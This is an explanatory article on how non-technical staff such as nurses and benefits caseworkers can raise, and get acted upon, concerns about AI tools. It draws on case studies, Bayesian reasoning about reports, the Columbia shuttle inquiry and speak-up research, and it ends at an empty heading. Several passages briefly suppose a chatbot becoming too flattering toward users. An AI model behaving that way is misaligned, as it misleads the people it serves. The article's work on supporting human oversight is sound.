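# How non-expert staff can credibly raise concerns about AI system behavior

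## Who sees AI systems misbehave, and what stands between seeing and being heard

Non-expert staff are people, including contractors, who work with or near an AI system but have not learned how to build or test one. They now work in hospitals, benefits offices, call centres and test cars, and many are highly skilled in their own jobs. They often see a system misbehave before its engineers do, because they are there when it happens, but they usually cannot explain why it happened. A nurse may be able to tell that an alert was wrong for a patient, but not whether the cause was bad data, a badly chosen threshold or a software update the night before. For such a concern to have any effect, the person has to raise it, a listener has to believe it, and somebody has to act on it.

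Some typical jobs, with what each brings into view:

| Job | What the person can observe | What an engineer tends to work from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ward nurse | The patient's skin, speech and movement, set against an alert or a risk score | The medical record and the alert's average accuracy |
| Benefits caseworker | The claimant's papers and story, set against the tool's result | The data fields that reached the tool |
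| Chat reviewer, who reads samples of chatbot conversations | Many conversations drifting the same wrong way | Counts from automatic filters |
| Vehicle test operator, who rides in a self-driving car ready to take over | Late braking and near misses that never became a crash | Sensor logs, mostly of events that triggered a recording |
| Data rater, who scores a model's answers for use in training | Instructions that reward a bad answer | Averaged scores |
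| Sales or support worker | What the chatbot promised a customer who is now on the phone | Ticket and sales totals |

In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Ziad Obermeyer, a health-policy professor at Berkeley, points out that predictive models mostly analyse electronic records, which don't capture how a patient walks or answers questions. In benefits work, the caseworker may be the only check on an AI tool's errors. A public register of government algorithms describes Avola, a tool that helps assess benefits claims, as support for a caseworker who makes the final decision. If the caseworker misses an error, an eligible person may lose the benefit, according to *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026). *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (2025) notes that engineers write most of the evaluations, so a hazard that stands out to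 someone in another role may never be tested for.

There is field evidence that non-expert staff notice real errors. At a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. From August 2016, a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls, without explaining it. Some scores were based on wrong inputs because a glitch made database queries return zeros for families that did have a history. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers sent for investigation almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher, and around 30 percent of the rest. Social workers then accepted for services more than half of the families they visited in the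 first group, and 15 percent in the second, which suggests that the call workers had noticed real risks that the displayed scores missed.

The workers heard the calls, could open the original records, and had learned the job before the tool existed, advantages that not all staff have. A later recruit might be more prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own observation. The workers also corrected individual cases without identifying the glitch, and a correction made quietly does not report the fault to anyone. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers might have detected the glitch if the tool had displayed its inputs, but might equally have trusted the display and stopped checking the records. Workers interviewed at the same agency for *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) had little or no chance to learn about the system.

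### Why the fault may be gone when someone looks

A chatbot composes its reply piece by piece, usually choosing each piece with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. Answers can vary even with the randomness turned off. Engineers at Thinking Machines Lab asked a large model the same question 1,000 times with the randomness setting at zero and got 80 different replies (cited in *GYROval*, 2026). *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the server processes each request in a batch with other users' requests, and the size of the batch can change how the computer carries out the arithmetic. That slightly shifts the model's ranking of possible next words, and once one word differs, the rest of the answer can differ too. Special software removes this variation but reduces the server's throughput by about a third, and hosted services do not currently guarantee identical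 answers.

An AI system can give different answers to the same question, so a manager who repeats the question and gets a sensible answer has not disproved a staff member's report. One bad answer is also weak evidence of how often bad answers occur.

A scoring tool like Allegheny's is more consistent, since the same inputs should give the same score. But De-Arteaga and colleagues could not later recreate the glitch for calls from before the tool's launch, because the error had arisen in live database queries and the stored data no longer contained it.

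Behavior can also change because the system itself has changed. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that providers may put a new version of a model behind the same name without telling anyone. OpenAI offers programmers a "fingerprint" field that helps them track such changes, but a caseworker using an office tool will normally never see it. A caseworker who says "it worked last week" may therefore be right but have no way to show what changed.

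Finally, users can seldom see what causes a problem. In 2023 the hospital system UC Davis Health began a trial of BioButton, a chest sensor that sent nurses alerts about changing vital signs. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, told Scientific American that the alerts gave no specifics and that she often found nothing when she followed them up. She could report that the alerts were unhelpful, but the device didn't show whether the sensor, the threshold or the patient's posture was to blame.

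### A fault, a misuse or a decision

Staff who say that "the AI is doing something wrong" may mean any of three things. The system may be faulty. A user may be misusing it, for instance by pasting confidential files into an unapproved chatbot. Or the employer may have made a bad decision about the system or its use, such as using a tool for an unsuitable job or knowingly allowing misuse.

The useful evidence of a fault is the input, the output and a reason for saying what the output should have been, and the report has to reach whoever maintains the system. A report of misuse needs evidence of what a person did and which rule it broke, and a manager or compliance office can usually deal with it. A complaint about an employer's decision relies on instructions, policies and staffing figures, and may need no proof that the system malfunctioned. It has to go to someone other than the person who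 made the decision, such as someone higher up, a union or a regulator.

It can be hard for staff to tell whether an AI system is misbehaving or doing what managers set it to do. Twenter (2026) reported in *HCA nurses raise questions over AI-enabled scheduling tool* that nurses at several hospitals of the American chain HCA complain that its scheduling tool, Timpani, ignores their shift preferences, and that they have concerns about staffing. By her own tally, one nurse requested 50 specific shifts over four months, and the software gave her different ones more than half the time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026), a summary of reporting by Wired. HCA replies that nursing leaders, not the tool, make the final decisions. The nurse's tally is good evidence that something is wrong, but it fits two explanations equally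 well. The software may be mishandling requests or meeting a lean staffing target that managers chose, and only someone who can see its settings can tell which.

Other complaints are plainly about decisions. *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (The Markup, 2026) reports that call-centre nurses at Kaiser Permanente object that monitoring tools and AI put speed and cost savings ahead of quality, which could be happening even if the tools are working as intended.

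The phrase "as intended" causes another problem, because designers and workers want different things from a system. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) defines a flaw as unexpected model behavior "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". This definition is workable where somebody has written the intent down, but it lets the designer's intent determine what counts as a flaw. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) identified 286 workplace incidents in a public database. They had a language model judge from news coverage which system traits had led to each incident, then compared these with the traits that 202 workers said they would want for the same tasks. In about 83 percent of the incidents they could match to a task, a trait that workers did not want contributed to the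 harm. For 74 percent of the mismatched tasks, developers in a parallel survey preferred the unwanted trait. Developers tended to prefer fast, basic systems, while workers wanted explainable, precise ones. The percentages are rough, because the surveyed developers had not built these systems and press coverage is a skewed sample. Still, the pattern makes it likely that some staff will report a fault and be told that the system is working as intended.

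### Speaking, being believed, getting action

Speaking up means telling a colleague or superior about a suspected danger, usually on the spot. Escalation means taking the concern to someone with more authority if the first listener does not resolve it. Whistleblowing is a broader term for reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. A channel is any route a concern can take, such as a manager, a hotline, a regulator or an independent adviser. When many reports arrive, someone has to do triage, a quick first sorting to decide which need a full investigation. Retaliation is punishing someone for a report, whether by dismissing, demoting or more quietly excluding them. The law protects only some reporters against it.

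A hypothetical case shows where a concern can get lost. Dana, a benefits caseworker, uses an AI tool that summarises applications. In one week she finds three summaries that leave out the applicant's disability.

Dana might say nothing. Three cases are not many, the tool is her director's favourite project, and she may have misunderstood how it works, so she corrects the three files and moves on. Or she might tell her supervisor, who runs one of the applications through the tool again, gets a complete summary and decides that Dana misread the first one. Or the supervisor might believe her and forward the complaint to the IT department, which says the tool is the vendor's responsibility. The vendor's contact address is for security problems, and nobody replies. None of these outcomes helps the next applicants, but they call for very different remedies. Encouraging Dana to be braver would not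 help in the third case, because she has already reported the problem.

Each failure has real counterparts. Park and Tangirala (2025) report in *Why Employees Stay Silent When They See Warning Signs of a Problem* that employees are less likely to speak up about ambiguous threats than clear ones, partly because they look to leaders to decide what the signs mean. *AI Governance and Speak-Up Culture*, a practitioner's commentary from the Compliance Podcast Network, adds an AI-specific concern, that staff may fear looking unsophisticated if they question a tool. Beebe felt something similar at UC Davis, where she thought managers saw nurses who asked questions as resistant to technology.

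Even experienced researchers find it hard to work out where to report an AI flaw, according to *FLARE-AI* (2026); developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of report, and recipients do not by default forward reports to others whom the flaw affects. In hospitals, the obstacle may be a lack of authority to override the software. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) opens with a composite nurse, based on real nurses' experiences, who spends a week looking for someone who can override the scheduling system and finds nobody. National Nurses United's *Risky Business* describes a survey by the union in which 29 percent of nurses said they could not override their hospital's software when they disagreed with how it classified a patient. The union campaigns on the issue, so the figure is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

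Scientific American reported a case in which all three steps happened within a few minutes. Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an AI system flagged an elderly woman for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The protocol called for intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, a sign of failing kidneys, and warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give the fluids anyway because of the alert. Hart refused, and a physician who had overheard the argument ordered a drug that raised the patient's blood pressure without adding fluid.

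The first person Hart told overruled him, and his concern led to action because someone with authority happened to overhear. That action covered only one patient. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, lists the AI as the cause, but a protocol had turned the alert into an order, and a report to the software's maker would have left that protocol in place.

### Borrowing from hospitals, aviation and hotlines

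There are few direct studies of how staff raise concerns about AI. Wells and Park find limited evidence even on how hospitals fit AI tools into daily care. Most knowledge of the three steps therefore comes from older settings: hospital wards, cockpits and corporate ethics hotlines.

Evidence from healthcare and transportation is worth using because whether a junior person contradicts a senior one, and whether the senior one listens, depends on rank, fear and habit, which predate the software. Those industries also have long experience of collecting reports from people who could not prove their case. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, calls for a similar reporting system for AI because many risks appear only after release. A single report may also be more useful in AI than on a hospital ward. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025),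 on a proposed standard form for flaw reports, says that a flaw in one system can turn up in others with similar training data or design.

The main limit is that a cockpit or an operating theatre usually has an agreed standard of correct behavior, while an AI system often has none. A listener who doubts the reporter can check whether the aircraft is at its assigned altitude or whether the surgeon is about to cut the correct knee. There is no similar way to check how agreeable a chatbot may be with a distressed customer. De-Arteaga and colleagues draw a related line between diagnosis, where people can in principle know the truth, and forecasts of what someone will do, where any human or machine will sometimes be wrong. Hospitals also lack agreed standards when the concern is about an AI tool. A consensus report from the American Nurses Association (2026) lists the lack of nursing-specific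 standards for evaluating AI among its main risks.

Findings from these industries therefore apply better to whether people speak up than to whether a listener can confirm the report, which requires something to check it against. Dana has the application form, and anyone can compare it with the summary. A chat reviewer who feels that a model has become too flattering first has to find a standard to judge it by, perhaps the company's published description of how the model should behave.

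## When a report without technical proof deserves a check

Dana, the caseworker whose AI tool left a disability out of three summaries, cannot show that the tool is faulty, but her supervisor doesn't need proof to spend some time looking into it. That takes much less evidence than withdrawing the tool or blaming its maker. A weak report can justify a check even when it will probably turn out to be wrong.

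### How often a single report is right

How much a report is worth depends on three numbers. The base rate is the share of situations that are dangerous. The hit rate is the share of dangerous situations that staff report, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless situations that they report.

Suppose an AI tool might be putting someone at risk in 1,000 situations and actually is in 20 of them, a base rate of 2 percent. If staff report 60 percent of the dangerous situations and 10 percent of the 980 harmless ones, they will make 12 correct reports and raise 98 false alarms. With 12 correct reports out of 110, any single report has about an 11 percent chance of being correct.

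Even with a 10 percent false-alarm rate, 98 of the 110 reports were wrong, because there were 49 harmless situations for every dangerous one. Each report still raised the chance of danger from 2 percent to 11, though a manager looking back at so many wrong reports might decide that the staff cannot judge the tool. The lack of a report also carries some information, since only 8 of the 890 unreported situations, or 0.9 percent, were dangerous.

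A quicker way to do this arithmetic is to divide the hit rate by the false-alarm rate, which gives 6, and multiply the odds of danger by that number. A report then raises the odds from 1:49 to 6:49. Real staff may do worse. The Allegheny hotline workers sent calls for investigation about twice as often when the displayed score was too low. If their decisions are treated as warnings about the score, they multiply the odds by only about 2, which would raise a 2 percent base rate to about 4 percent.

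Dana's supervisor ran one application again and got a complete summary. If a real fault appears in only one run out of five, a clean run like this is almost as likely with the fault as without it. By the same method, the chance of danger falls only from 11 percent to 9. Ten clean runs would bring it down to about 1 percent, provided nobody had changed the system in the meantime.

### A second report, and ten copies of the first

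Suppose a second employee, who has not spoken to the first, reports the same situation. On average, the second employee would also report 7.2 (60 percent) of the 12 dangerous situations that the first reported, and 9.8 (10 percent) of the 98 false alarms. Of the 17 situations that both report, 7.2 are dangerous, so the second report raises the chance of danger to about 42 percent. A third independent report would raise it to about 82 percent.

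These figures assume that the two people make mistakes independently. Two caseworkers who took the same training course may misread the same correct summary in the same way. If the second repeated 30 percent of the first one's false alarms instead of 10 percent, the chance after two reports would be only 20 percent.

At the far end, ten people have all seen the same screenshot. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) considered how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree. He showed that a second believer adds evidence only if that person is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. A guru's blind followers and people who repeat a rumour fail this test. If 80 percent of the staff who receive a screenshot would forward it whether or not it shows a real fault, each forwarded copy multiplies the odds of a real fault by 80 divided by 80, which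 is 1, so ten copies leave the chance at 11 percent.

Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument needs an illegitimate assumption. The dispute matters less to a supervisor, who can ask each of the ten what they saw for themselves. Anyone who has since checked their own files and found the same omission has added evidence. Goldman accepts that a person who hears a claim from someone else and then tests it is partly independent.

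### The rule for checking

A check is worth doing when the chance of danger, multiplied by the harm the check would prevent, is greater than the cost of the check.

If *p* is the chance of danger, *L* the harm if nobody checks, *A* the part of that harm a check would avert, and *C* the cost of the check, then the expected loss is *pL* without a check and *C* + *p*(*L* − *A*) with one. The second formula includes both the cost of the check and the expected harm it cannot prevent. A check therefore lowers the expected loss whenever *pA* is greater than *C*.

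Suppose that catching a fault in Dana's tool now would prevent $40,000 of harm from wrongly refused benefits and the resulting appeals. Having a colleague compare a batch of recent summaries with the application forms would cost $1,000, and an outside audit would cost $10,000.

| Evidence so far | Chance of danger | Expected harm averted by a check | $1,000 comparison | $10,000 audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
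| Base rate only | 2% | $800 | Not worth it | Not worth it |
| One report | 11% | About $4,400 | Worth it | Not worth it |
| Two independent reports | 42% | About $16,900 | Worth it | Worth it |

The comparison is worth doing once the chance of danger exceeds 2.5 percent, and the audit once it exceeds 25 percent. Dana's report alone therefore justifies the comparison. If the comparison reveals more omissions, the audit may be worthwhile too.

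This calculation should include only the harm that the check would prevent. A comparison that catches half of all faults prevents half the harm, so the chance of danger must be twice as high to justify it as it would be for a check that catches every fault. The office pays for the check, but most of the harm falls on applicants, so a manager who counts only the office's losses will check too rarely.

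The rule applies only to checking a report. Suspending the tool has drawbacks, perhaps including slower payments to everyone. If the concern is that a colleague has misused the tool, disciplining that colleague on an 11 percent chance would usually punish someone innocent.

### What happens when everyone reports

If staff need no proof, they may report everything, and investigators may stop paying attention. Suppose that under a more welcoming policy staff report 80 percent of dangerous situations and 20 percent of harmless ones. The office now gets 212 reports, 16 of them correct. If investigators stay alert, the 102 additional checks cost $102,000 and uncover four more dangers, and finding those is worth $160,000. But if the false alarms dull their attention so much that they miss 30 percent of the dangers reported, they find about 11, fewer than the 12 they would have found under the old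 policy.

Triage can change this. Suppose someone spends $50 worth of time on each of the 212 reports and discards three-quarters of the false alarms, but also mistakenly discards one in ten of the real dangers. About 63 reports go on to the $1,000 check, and 14 of them describe real dangers. The triage and checks together cost about $74,000. Checking each of the original 110 reports would have cost $110,000 and found 12 real dangers.

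Triage can take this little effort only when there is something to check the report against, as there is for Dana's summaries but not for a chat reviewer's feeling that a model flatters too much. Keeping discarded reports also helps, because an independent report a month later is much more useful if someone can match it to an earlier one.

Staff also filter some of their own concerns before reporting them. Miceli and Near (1985), in *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions*, analysed questionnaires from nearly 8,600 employees of 15 organisations. Employees who believed they had seen wrongdoing were more likely to report it if they had convincing evidence and if it was serious. This makes a flood of trivial reports less likely, but it also means that staff never report some correct concerns because their evidence is weak.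 Requiring proof would probably hold back more of them.

The dollar figures and rates in these examples are invented, so an office using the rule would have to estimate its own. It could start with the substantiation rate, the share of investigated reports that the investigator finds at least partly correct. In the first example the rate would be 11 percent, yet at those costs all 110 checks were worth making, so a low rate doesn't necessarily mean that the reporting channel is bad.

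### Who has to prove what

Whoever bears the burden of proof loses if the evidence is inconclusive. If the reporter bears it, an unproven danger is treated as no danger and work continues, but if the system's owner bears it, the owner has to show that the system is safe.

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 shows what can go wrong when the burden of proof falls on the people raising a concern. The day after launch, NASA staff saw on film that a large piece of foam had struck the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) counts three requests for pictures of the wing in orbit. A defence department representative had begun to identify suitable equipment when a shuttle manager had the work stopped. Managers asked who wanted the pictures but did not weigh the merits of the request. The shuttle broke up on its return, and all seven crew members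 died.

The engineers thought pictures of the wing were necessary because their own assessment of the strike was so uncertain. They had used a model that was not designed for such large debris, and they concluded that the strike did not threaten the flight. They did not claim to know that the wing was broken. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, managers required them to prove that the shuttle was unsafe and refused them the images that could have settled the question. The board judged that operations must be proved safe and that "NASA inverted this burden of proof."

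Under the rule for checking, the request was strong. Taking pictures would have been a small burden compared with the loss of seven lives, though their value depended on whether anyone could have acted on them. NASA studied that question after the accident and concluded that a second shuttle might have reached the crew in time if managers had confirmed the damage before the seventh day of the flight and the hurried launch preparations had gone without problems.

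Those engineers had film, training and colleagues who agreed with them. A caseworker has fewer resources and faces the same problem if they must prove a fault before anyone opens the system's logs, because the proof is probably in the logs.

It makes more sense to split the burden of proof between the reporter and the system's owner than to put all of it on either one. If the owner carried all of it, any complaint could shut down any system, because nobody can prove that a chatbot will never give a bad answer. The reporter should describe what happened and why it looked wrong, in enough detail to raise the estimated chance of danger above the threshold for a check. The owner, who has the logs and the settings, then has to investigate and show what the check covered. Whistleblower laws that protect reporters who had a reasonable belief, even a mistaken one, divide the task in a similar way.

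### Whose report gets the check

Listeners often fail to give a report the weight it deserves, though we have assumed so far that they do. Two theories, one from philosophy and one from management research, explain why this happens.

In *Testimonial Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007) uses that term for cases where prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker less credibility than the evidence warrants. One of her examples comes from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Marge Sherwood has sound reasons but no proof when she suspects, correctly, that Tom Ripley has murdered her fiancé. The fiancé's father answers that "there's female intuition, and then there are facts," using her sex as a reason to stop listening.

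Fricker calls the injustice systematic when the prejudice affects a person in many parts of life, as prejudices about race, sex and class do. It is incidental when the prejudice is confined to one setting, as in her example of a conference where scientists dismiss whatever philosophers of science say. Disdain for "non-technical" staff would usually be incidental in this sense, though a low-paid contractor may well face both kinds.

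Fricker does not think that doubting a speaker is always unjust. A listener's duty is to believe a speaker as far as the evidence suggests she is telling the truth, and an honest mistake about someone's expertise wrongs nobody. An engineer can fairly doubt a nurse who says that a software update broke the sepsis alert, because she is guessing at a cause outside her training, but he has no such reason to doubt her when she says that the patient had a dialysis catheter. Fricker's account therefore predicts that a non-expert will be believed less than an expert even about things both can see equally well.

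A manager orders a check only when the estimated chance of danger passes a threshold, so discounting reports even moderately can prevent one. Suppose two receptionists independently report a fault, and the manager lets each report multiply the odds of danger by 3 when it should multiply them by 6. The manager then estimates the chance of danger at 16 percent instead of 42 percent and does not order the $10,000 audit. An honest misjudgment of the same size would leave the people at risk just as unprotected.

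Near and Miceli's *Organizational Dissidence* (1985) treats a person as powerful to the extent that the organisation depends on them. It proposes that powerful members may be more credible, and that organisations are more likely to correct wrongdoing when a credible person alleges it, perhaps because leaders fear that the public would side with that person. An employee who is easy to replace has less protection against retaliation. Organisations also resist complaints more, whoever makes them, when they depend on the activity in question. Near and Miceli offered these as propositions to test, and an earlier study of how far organisations depended on their whistleblowers had used crude measures and found mixed results. *Effective Whistle-Blowing* (1995) still described the evidence on what makes whistleblowers succeed as "woefully absent."

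Both theories predict that a contract chat reviewer will get a poor hearing, but they point to different remedies. If prejudice is the main obstacle, hiding the reporter's name and job from whoever does the triage should help, because the screenshot is then judged on its own. If power is the main obstacle, hiding the name does little, because management still has no reason to fear ignoring the report. The reviewer would do better to find an ally whom the organisation needs, or an outside body that can penalise inaction. The theories also differ when the employer cannot easily do without the tool. Near and Miceli would then expect even a respected senior physician to meet resistance, which nothing in Fricker's account predicts.

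## Whether junior staff speak up: surveys and simulations

Even a manager who weighs every report fairly can't act on a concern that nobody raises. Dana's first option was to correct her three files and say nothing. Researchers have studied how often junior staff stay silent, and why, mostly in hospitals. Some survey staff about what they would do in an imagined situation, or what they did last month. A survey can reach a thousand people but depends on their candour and memory. Other researchers put staff in a simulated emergency with a senior colleague who has secretly agreed to make a mistake, and watch what happens. This shows actual behavior, though usually that of only a few people, who know that it is an exercise.

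### What staff say they would do

Schwappach and Gehring (2014), in *Silence That Can Be Dangerous*, gave 1,013 nurses, doctors and other cancer-care staff in Switzerland four short written cases (vignettes). In each, a colleague made a mistake or broke a safety rule, and someone had to step in at once to protect the patient. About half the respondents came from nine hospital departments and half from the national association of oncology nurses. The response rate was 65 percent.

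The researchers wrote eight versions of each case by varying three details. In the hand-disinfection case, for example, the person at fault was a nurse or a doctor, other staff were or weren't present, and the patient was or wasn't paying attention. Each respondent got a random version of each case, so the researchers could see how each detail affected the answers. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 the potential harm, their discomfort about speaking up, the difficulty of deciding what to do, and how likely they were to speak up. The table counts anyone who rated that likelihood above 4 as willing to speak up.

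| Case | Average harm rating | Willing to speak up | Lowest and highest version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervisor misses a prescription error | 5.7 | 89% | 74% to 96% |
| Colleague skips hand disinfection | 5.7 | 68% | 45% to 81% |
| Nurse breaks a rule in preparing medication | 5.8 | 90% | 82% to 94% |
| Doctor breaks a rule in a lumbar puncture | 5.6 | 79% | 59% to 92% |

Respondents thought the four cases were about equally dangerous, yet they were much less willing to mention the missed hand disinfection. They were least willing in the two versions where a senior doctor forgot it. They were also less willing if the patient was paying attention. In the prescription case, an audience of colleagues made them less willing to speak up, and a more dangerous drug made them more willing. A senior doctor may hear a reminder to clean their hands as an accusation of carelessness when a patient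 is listening.

Staff without managerial roles rated the harm as high as managers did, but they found the decision harder and felt more uncomfortable about speaking up. Across all the cases, the odds of being willing to speak up were 1.71 times as high for managers as for other staff. Given the share of managers among respondents, this implies that roughly 87 percent of managers and 79 percent of other staff were willing. For hand disinfection, the only individual case with a statistically clear difference, the figures would be about 82 and 64 percent. Because junior staff already saw as much danger as managers did, teaching them to recognise it would do little to close the gap.

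These staff could usually point to a known rule, while a caseworker with a doubtful AI summary has less to support a concern. Okuyama, Wagner and Bijnen (2014), in *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, reviewed 26 studies and, like Park and Tangirala, found that ambiguity discourages people from speaking up. People also hesitated when they felt they knew too little. However, criticising software may be easier than criticising a colleague, unless the director strongly favours the software.

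Students were far less willing to speak up than qualified staff. In *Speaking up about patient safety concerns*, Hoffmann, Schwarz and colleagues (2022) asked 118 nursing students in Graz, Austria, to imagine a senior physician who forgets to disinfect his hands. On average, the students rated the risk of harm at 5.8 out of 7 and their likelihood of saying anything at 2.6. Even the least favourable version of the Swiss hand-disinfection case averaged 3.8, although the two surveys differ in country and wording. Asked what held them back, 64 percent of the students chose fear of a negative reaction, 62 percent said they could not predict the reaction, and 42 percent thought speaking up would be ineffective.

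The more experienced students said they were less likely to speak up. Those in their fifth or sixth semester rated their likelihood at 2.3, compared with 3.1 for those in their second or third. The more experienced students also felt less safe about speaking up and more resigned. Hospital placements may teach students to keep quiet, but the survey compared different students at one time instead of following the same students through training. The more experienced students also found the scene more realistic, so they may have predicted their own behavior more accurately.

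### What staff remember doing

In the same questionnaire, 76 percent of the students said they had raised a specific safety concern at least once in the previous four weeks, and 71 percent said they had kept one to themselves at least once. At least 47 percent must therefore have done both, so it is misleading to divide staff into those who speak up and those who don't. At some point, 43 percent had stayed silent with information that might have prevented an incident.

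Qualified staff reported staying silent less often. Schwappach and Niederhauser (2019), in *Speaking up about patient safety in psychiatric hospitals*, asked staff at six Swiss psychiatric hospitals similar questions. Of the 817 who answered, 65 percent had been worried about patient safety in the past four weeks. A quarter had withheld a concern, and 13 percent had stayed silent with information that might have prevented an incident. However, only 23 percent of those invited took part, and people who avoid raising concerns may also avoid questionnaires about it.

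In this survey, too, staff of lower rank noticed problems about as often as managers but spoke up less and withheld concerns more. The differences were small. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (very often), managers averaged 2.1 for speaking up and other staff 1.9. Nurses noticed more to be concerned about than doctors or psychologists did, so they reported both speaking up and staying silent more often. Counting reports by job would make nurses look like the most outspoken group and would miss the concerns they kept to themselves.

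Bienefeld and Grote's *Silence That May Kill* (2012) reports a survey of 1,751 airline crew members, who had stayed silent on about half the occasions when they felt a need to speak up. First officers, who sit beside the captain, and pursers, who lead the cabin crew, were silent most often, followed by flight attendants and then captains, so silence did not simply increase as rank fell. The main reasons were fear of damaging a relationship, fear of punishment and the pressure to keep the operation moving, and the ranks differed in how often they gave each. First officers and pursers may have been silent more often because they deal with the captain directly and have a working relationship to lose.

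In all these accounts, people describe their own silence, often some time afterwards. *Trade-offs between voice and silence*, an interview study with cancer-care staff, warns that clinicians who describe a risk as low may be excusing their own failure to mention it. Watching a real ward doesn't solve this either, because an observer cannot easily tell a nurse who is withholding a concern from one who has none.

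### When a senior colleague makes a planted mistake

A simulation can give every participant the same thing to object to. In *Facing hierarchy* (2022), Garber, Posner and colleagues tested eight doctors in Ottawa who were in their third or fourth year of specialist training in obstetrics. Each saw an abnormal fetal heart tracing that called for an urgent caesarean section. The supervising physician, played by a fifth-year trainee, took no action. The two had already done two ordinary simulations together that day, and the junior doctor did not know that the senior one had received a script for the third.

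The researchers interviewed all eight doctors afterwards and identified three ways of communicating. The mildest, which they called messaging, was to report the tracing and leave the supervisor to interpret it. Doctors who did this often felt they had done their duty, since the decision and the responsibility now belonged to someone else. In the interpretive approach, the doctor chose and framed the facts so that the supervisor would reach the right conclusion without being told. One doctor who tried this avoided phrases like "this baby might die" and later reasoned that a delay would probably have made no difference. In the most forceful approach, advocacy, the doctor openly argued for the operation, prepared to move the patient without the supervisor's agreement, or looked for allies among nurses and other colleagues.

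Sending a message can look like speaking up even when it doesn't convey the concern. If Dana forwards three summaries to her supervisor with the note "these look a bit short," the supervisor may not realise that she thinks people could lose their benefits. She doesn't need to guess the cause, but she should say what harm she expects and what she wants to happen.

The doctors gave reasons much like those in the surveys. They doubted their own judgment because they were still learning, they worried about getting a job later, and they did not want the patient to lose confidence in the team. One said she had not challenged the decision because the supervisor was "a staff" and she was in training, even though she knew a fellow trainee was playing the supervisor.

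Eight interviews can show how people handle such a moment but not how many would stay silent, and Garber and colleagues did not measure the size of any effect. They do cite an earlier simulation in which trainee anaesthetists struggled to argue against a supervisor's error whether the hierarchy was steep or flat, so a friendlier senior may not be enough. People may also behave differently at work than in a simulation. *Maybe I'm not that approachable*, a simulation study of team leaders, does not claim that its participants would act the same way in practice. In a simulation, people may be braver because no real patient can be hurt, or more passive because they expect the instructors to step in. Simulations may also leave out several things that help on a real ward. One of the Ottawa doctors said she would have involved the charge nurse there, but the simulation didn't include one.

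### Scripts for speaking up

When junior staff know that something is wrong but can't find an acceptable way to say it, giving them the words in advance may help. One such script is the two-challenge rule, which KevinMD (2013), a medical blog, describes as adapted from aviation and widely taught in courses on managing anaesthesia crises. A crew member who sees a danger states it, then repeats it if there is no adequate response. If the second challenge also fails, the crew member acts. In a cockpit this can mean taking the controls, on the assumption that a pilot who ignores two clear challenges may be incapacitated. A nurse can't usually take over an operation, so in a hospital the last step is normally to call someone more senior.

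Nurses in Bihar, India, learned the rule in a training programme on dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy. In *Simulation-enhanced nurse mentoring to improve preeclampsia and eclampsia care*, one of their mentors recalls that when doctors wanted to give only a diuretic, they objected with a reason and an alternative. They told the doctors that a diuretic would not prevent convulsions, and named a different drug that was needed for the blood pressure.

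A second script, called CUS, consists of three sentences of rising strength: "I am concerned," "I am uncomfortable," and "This is a safety issue." When the whole team learns these phrases, a colleague who hears the third knows it is a request to stop. The script works much less well if only the junior staff are trained.

PACE (probe, alert, challenge, emergency) is a four-step version that begins with a question and ends with an intervention. Suppose Dana's supervisor is about to send a batch of refusal letters based on the AI summaries.

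| Step | Purpose | What Dana might say |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe | Draw attention to the problem with a question | "Did you notice that this summary doesn't mention a disability? The form lists one on page 3." |
| Alert | State the danger | "That's the third one this week. If we decide from these summaries, we could refuse people who qualify." |
| Challenge | Object and propose something else | "It came out complete when you ran it again, but the tool doesn't always give the same answer. Can we read the forms before these letters go out?" |
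| Emergency | Stop the action or go to someone with more authority | "I can't sign these refusals. Please hold them while I call the head of benefits." |

Dana begins with something her supervisor can look up in a minute. She never says why the tool is leaving things out, because she doesn't know. In her third line, she answers the objection that one good rerun proves her wrong and asks for a delay of a few hours, which is much easier to grant than a request to scrap the tool. The last line is for imminent harm. Adam Hart, the nurse in Nevada, reached that point within minutes when he refused to give the fluids the sepsis protocol called for.

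These scripts come from places where the listener is in the room and can fix the problem. If Dana's supervisor agrees with her and forwards the complaint to the IT department, Dana has nobody to challenge a second time. She would need to ask for a reply by a set date and decide in advance whom to approach if none comes. The chat reviewer worried about flattery would struggle even with the first line, because that reviewer has no equivalent of page 3 to point to.

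Some nurses use other tactics for dangers that develop slowly. The studies that Okuyama and colleagues reviewed describe nurses who collected facts, ran small tests and worked behind the scenes before raising an issue that wasn't urgent. These nurses explained that they wanted to help the caregivers as well as the patient, and they sometimes took the concern to a nurse manager instead of the person at fault. This approach suits many AI faults better than a cockpit script does, as long as gathering evidence doesn't become a reason to delay reporting.

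### Whether training changes behavior

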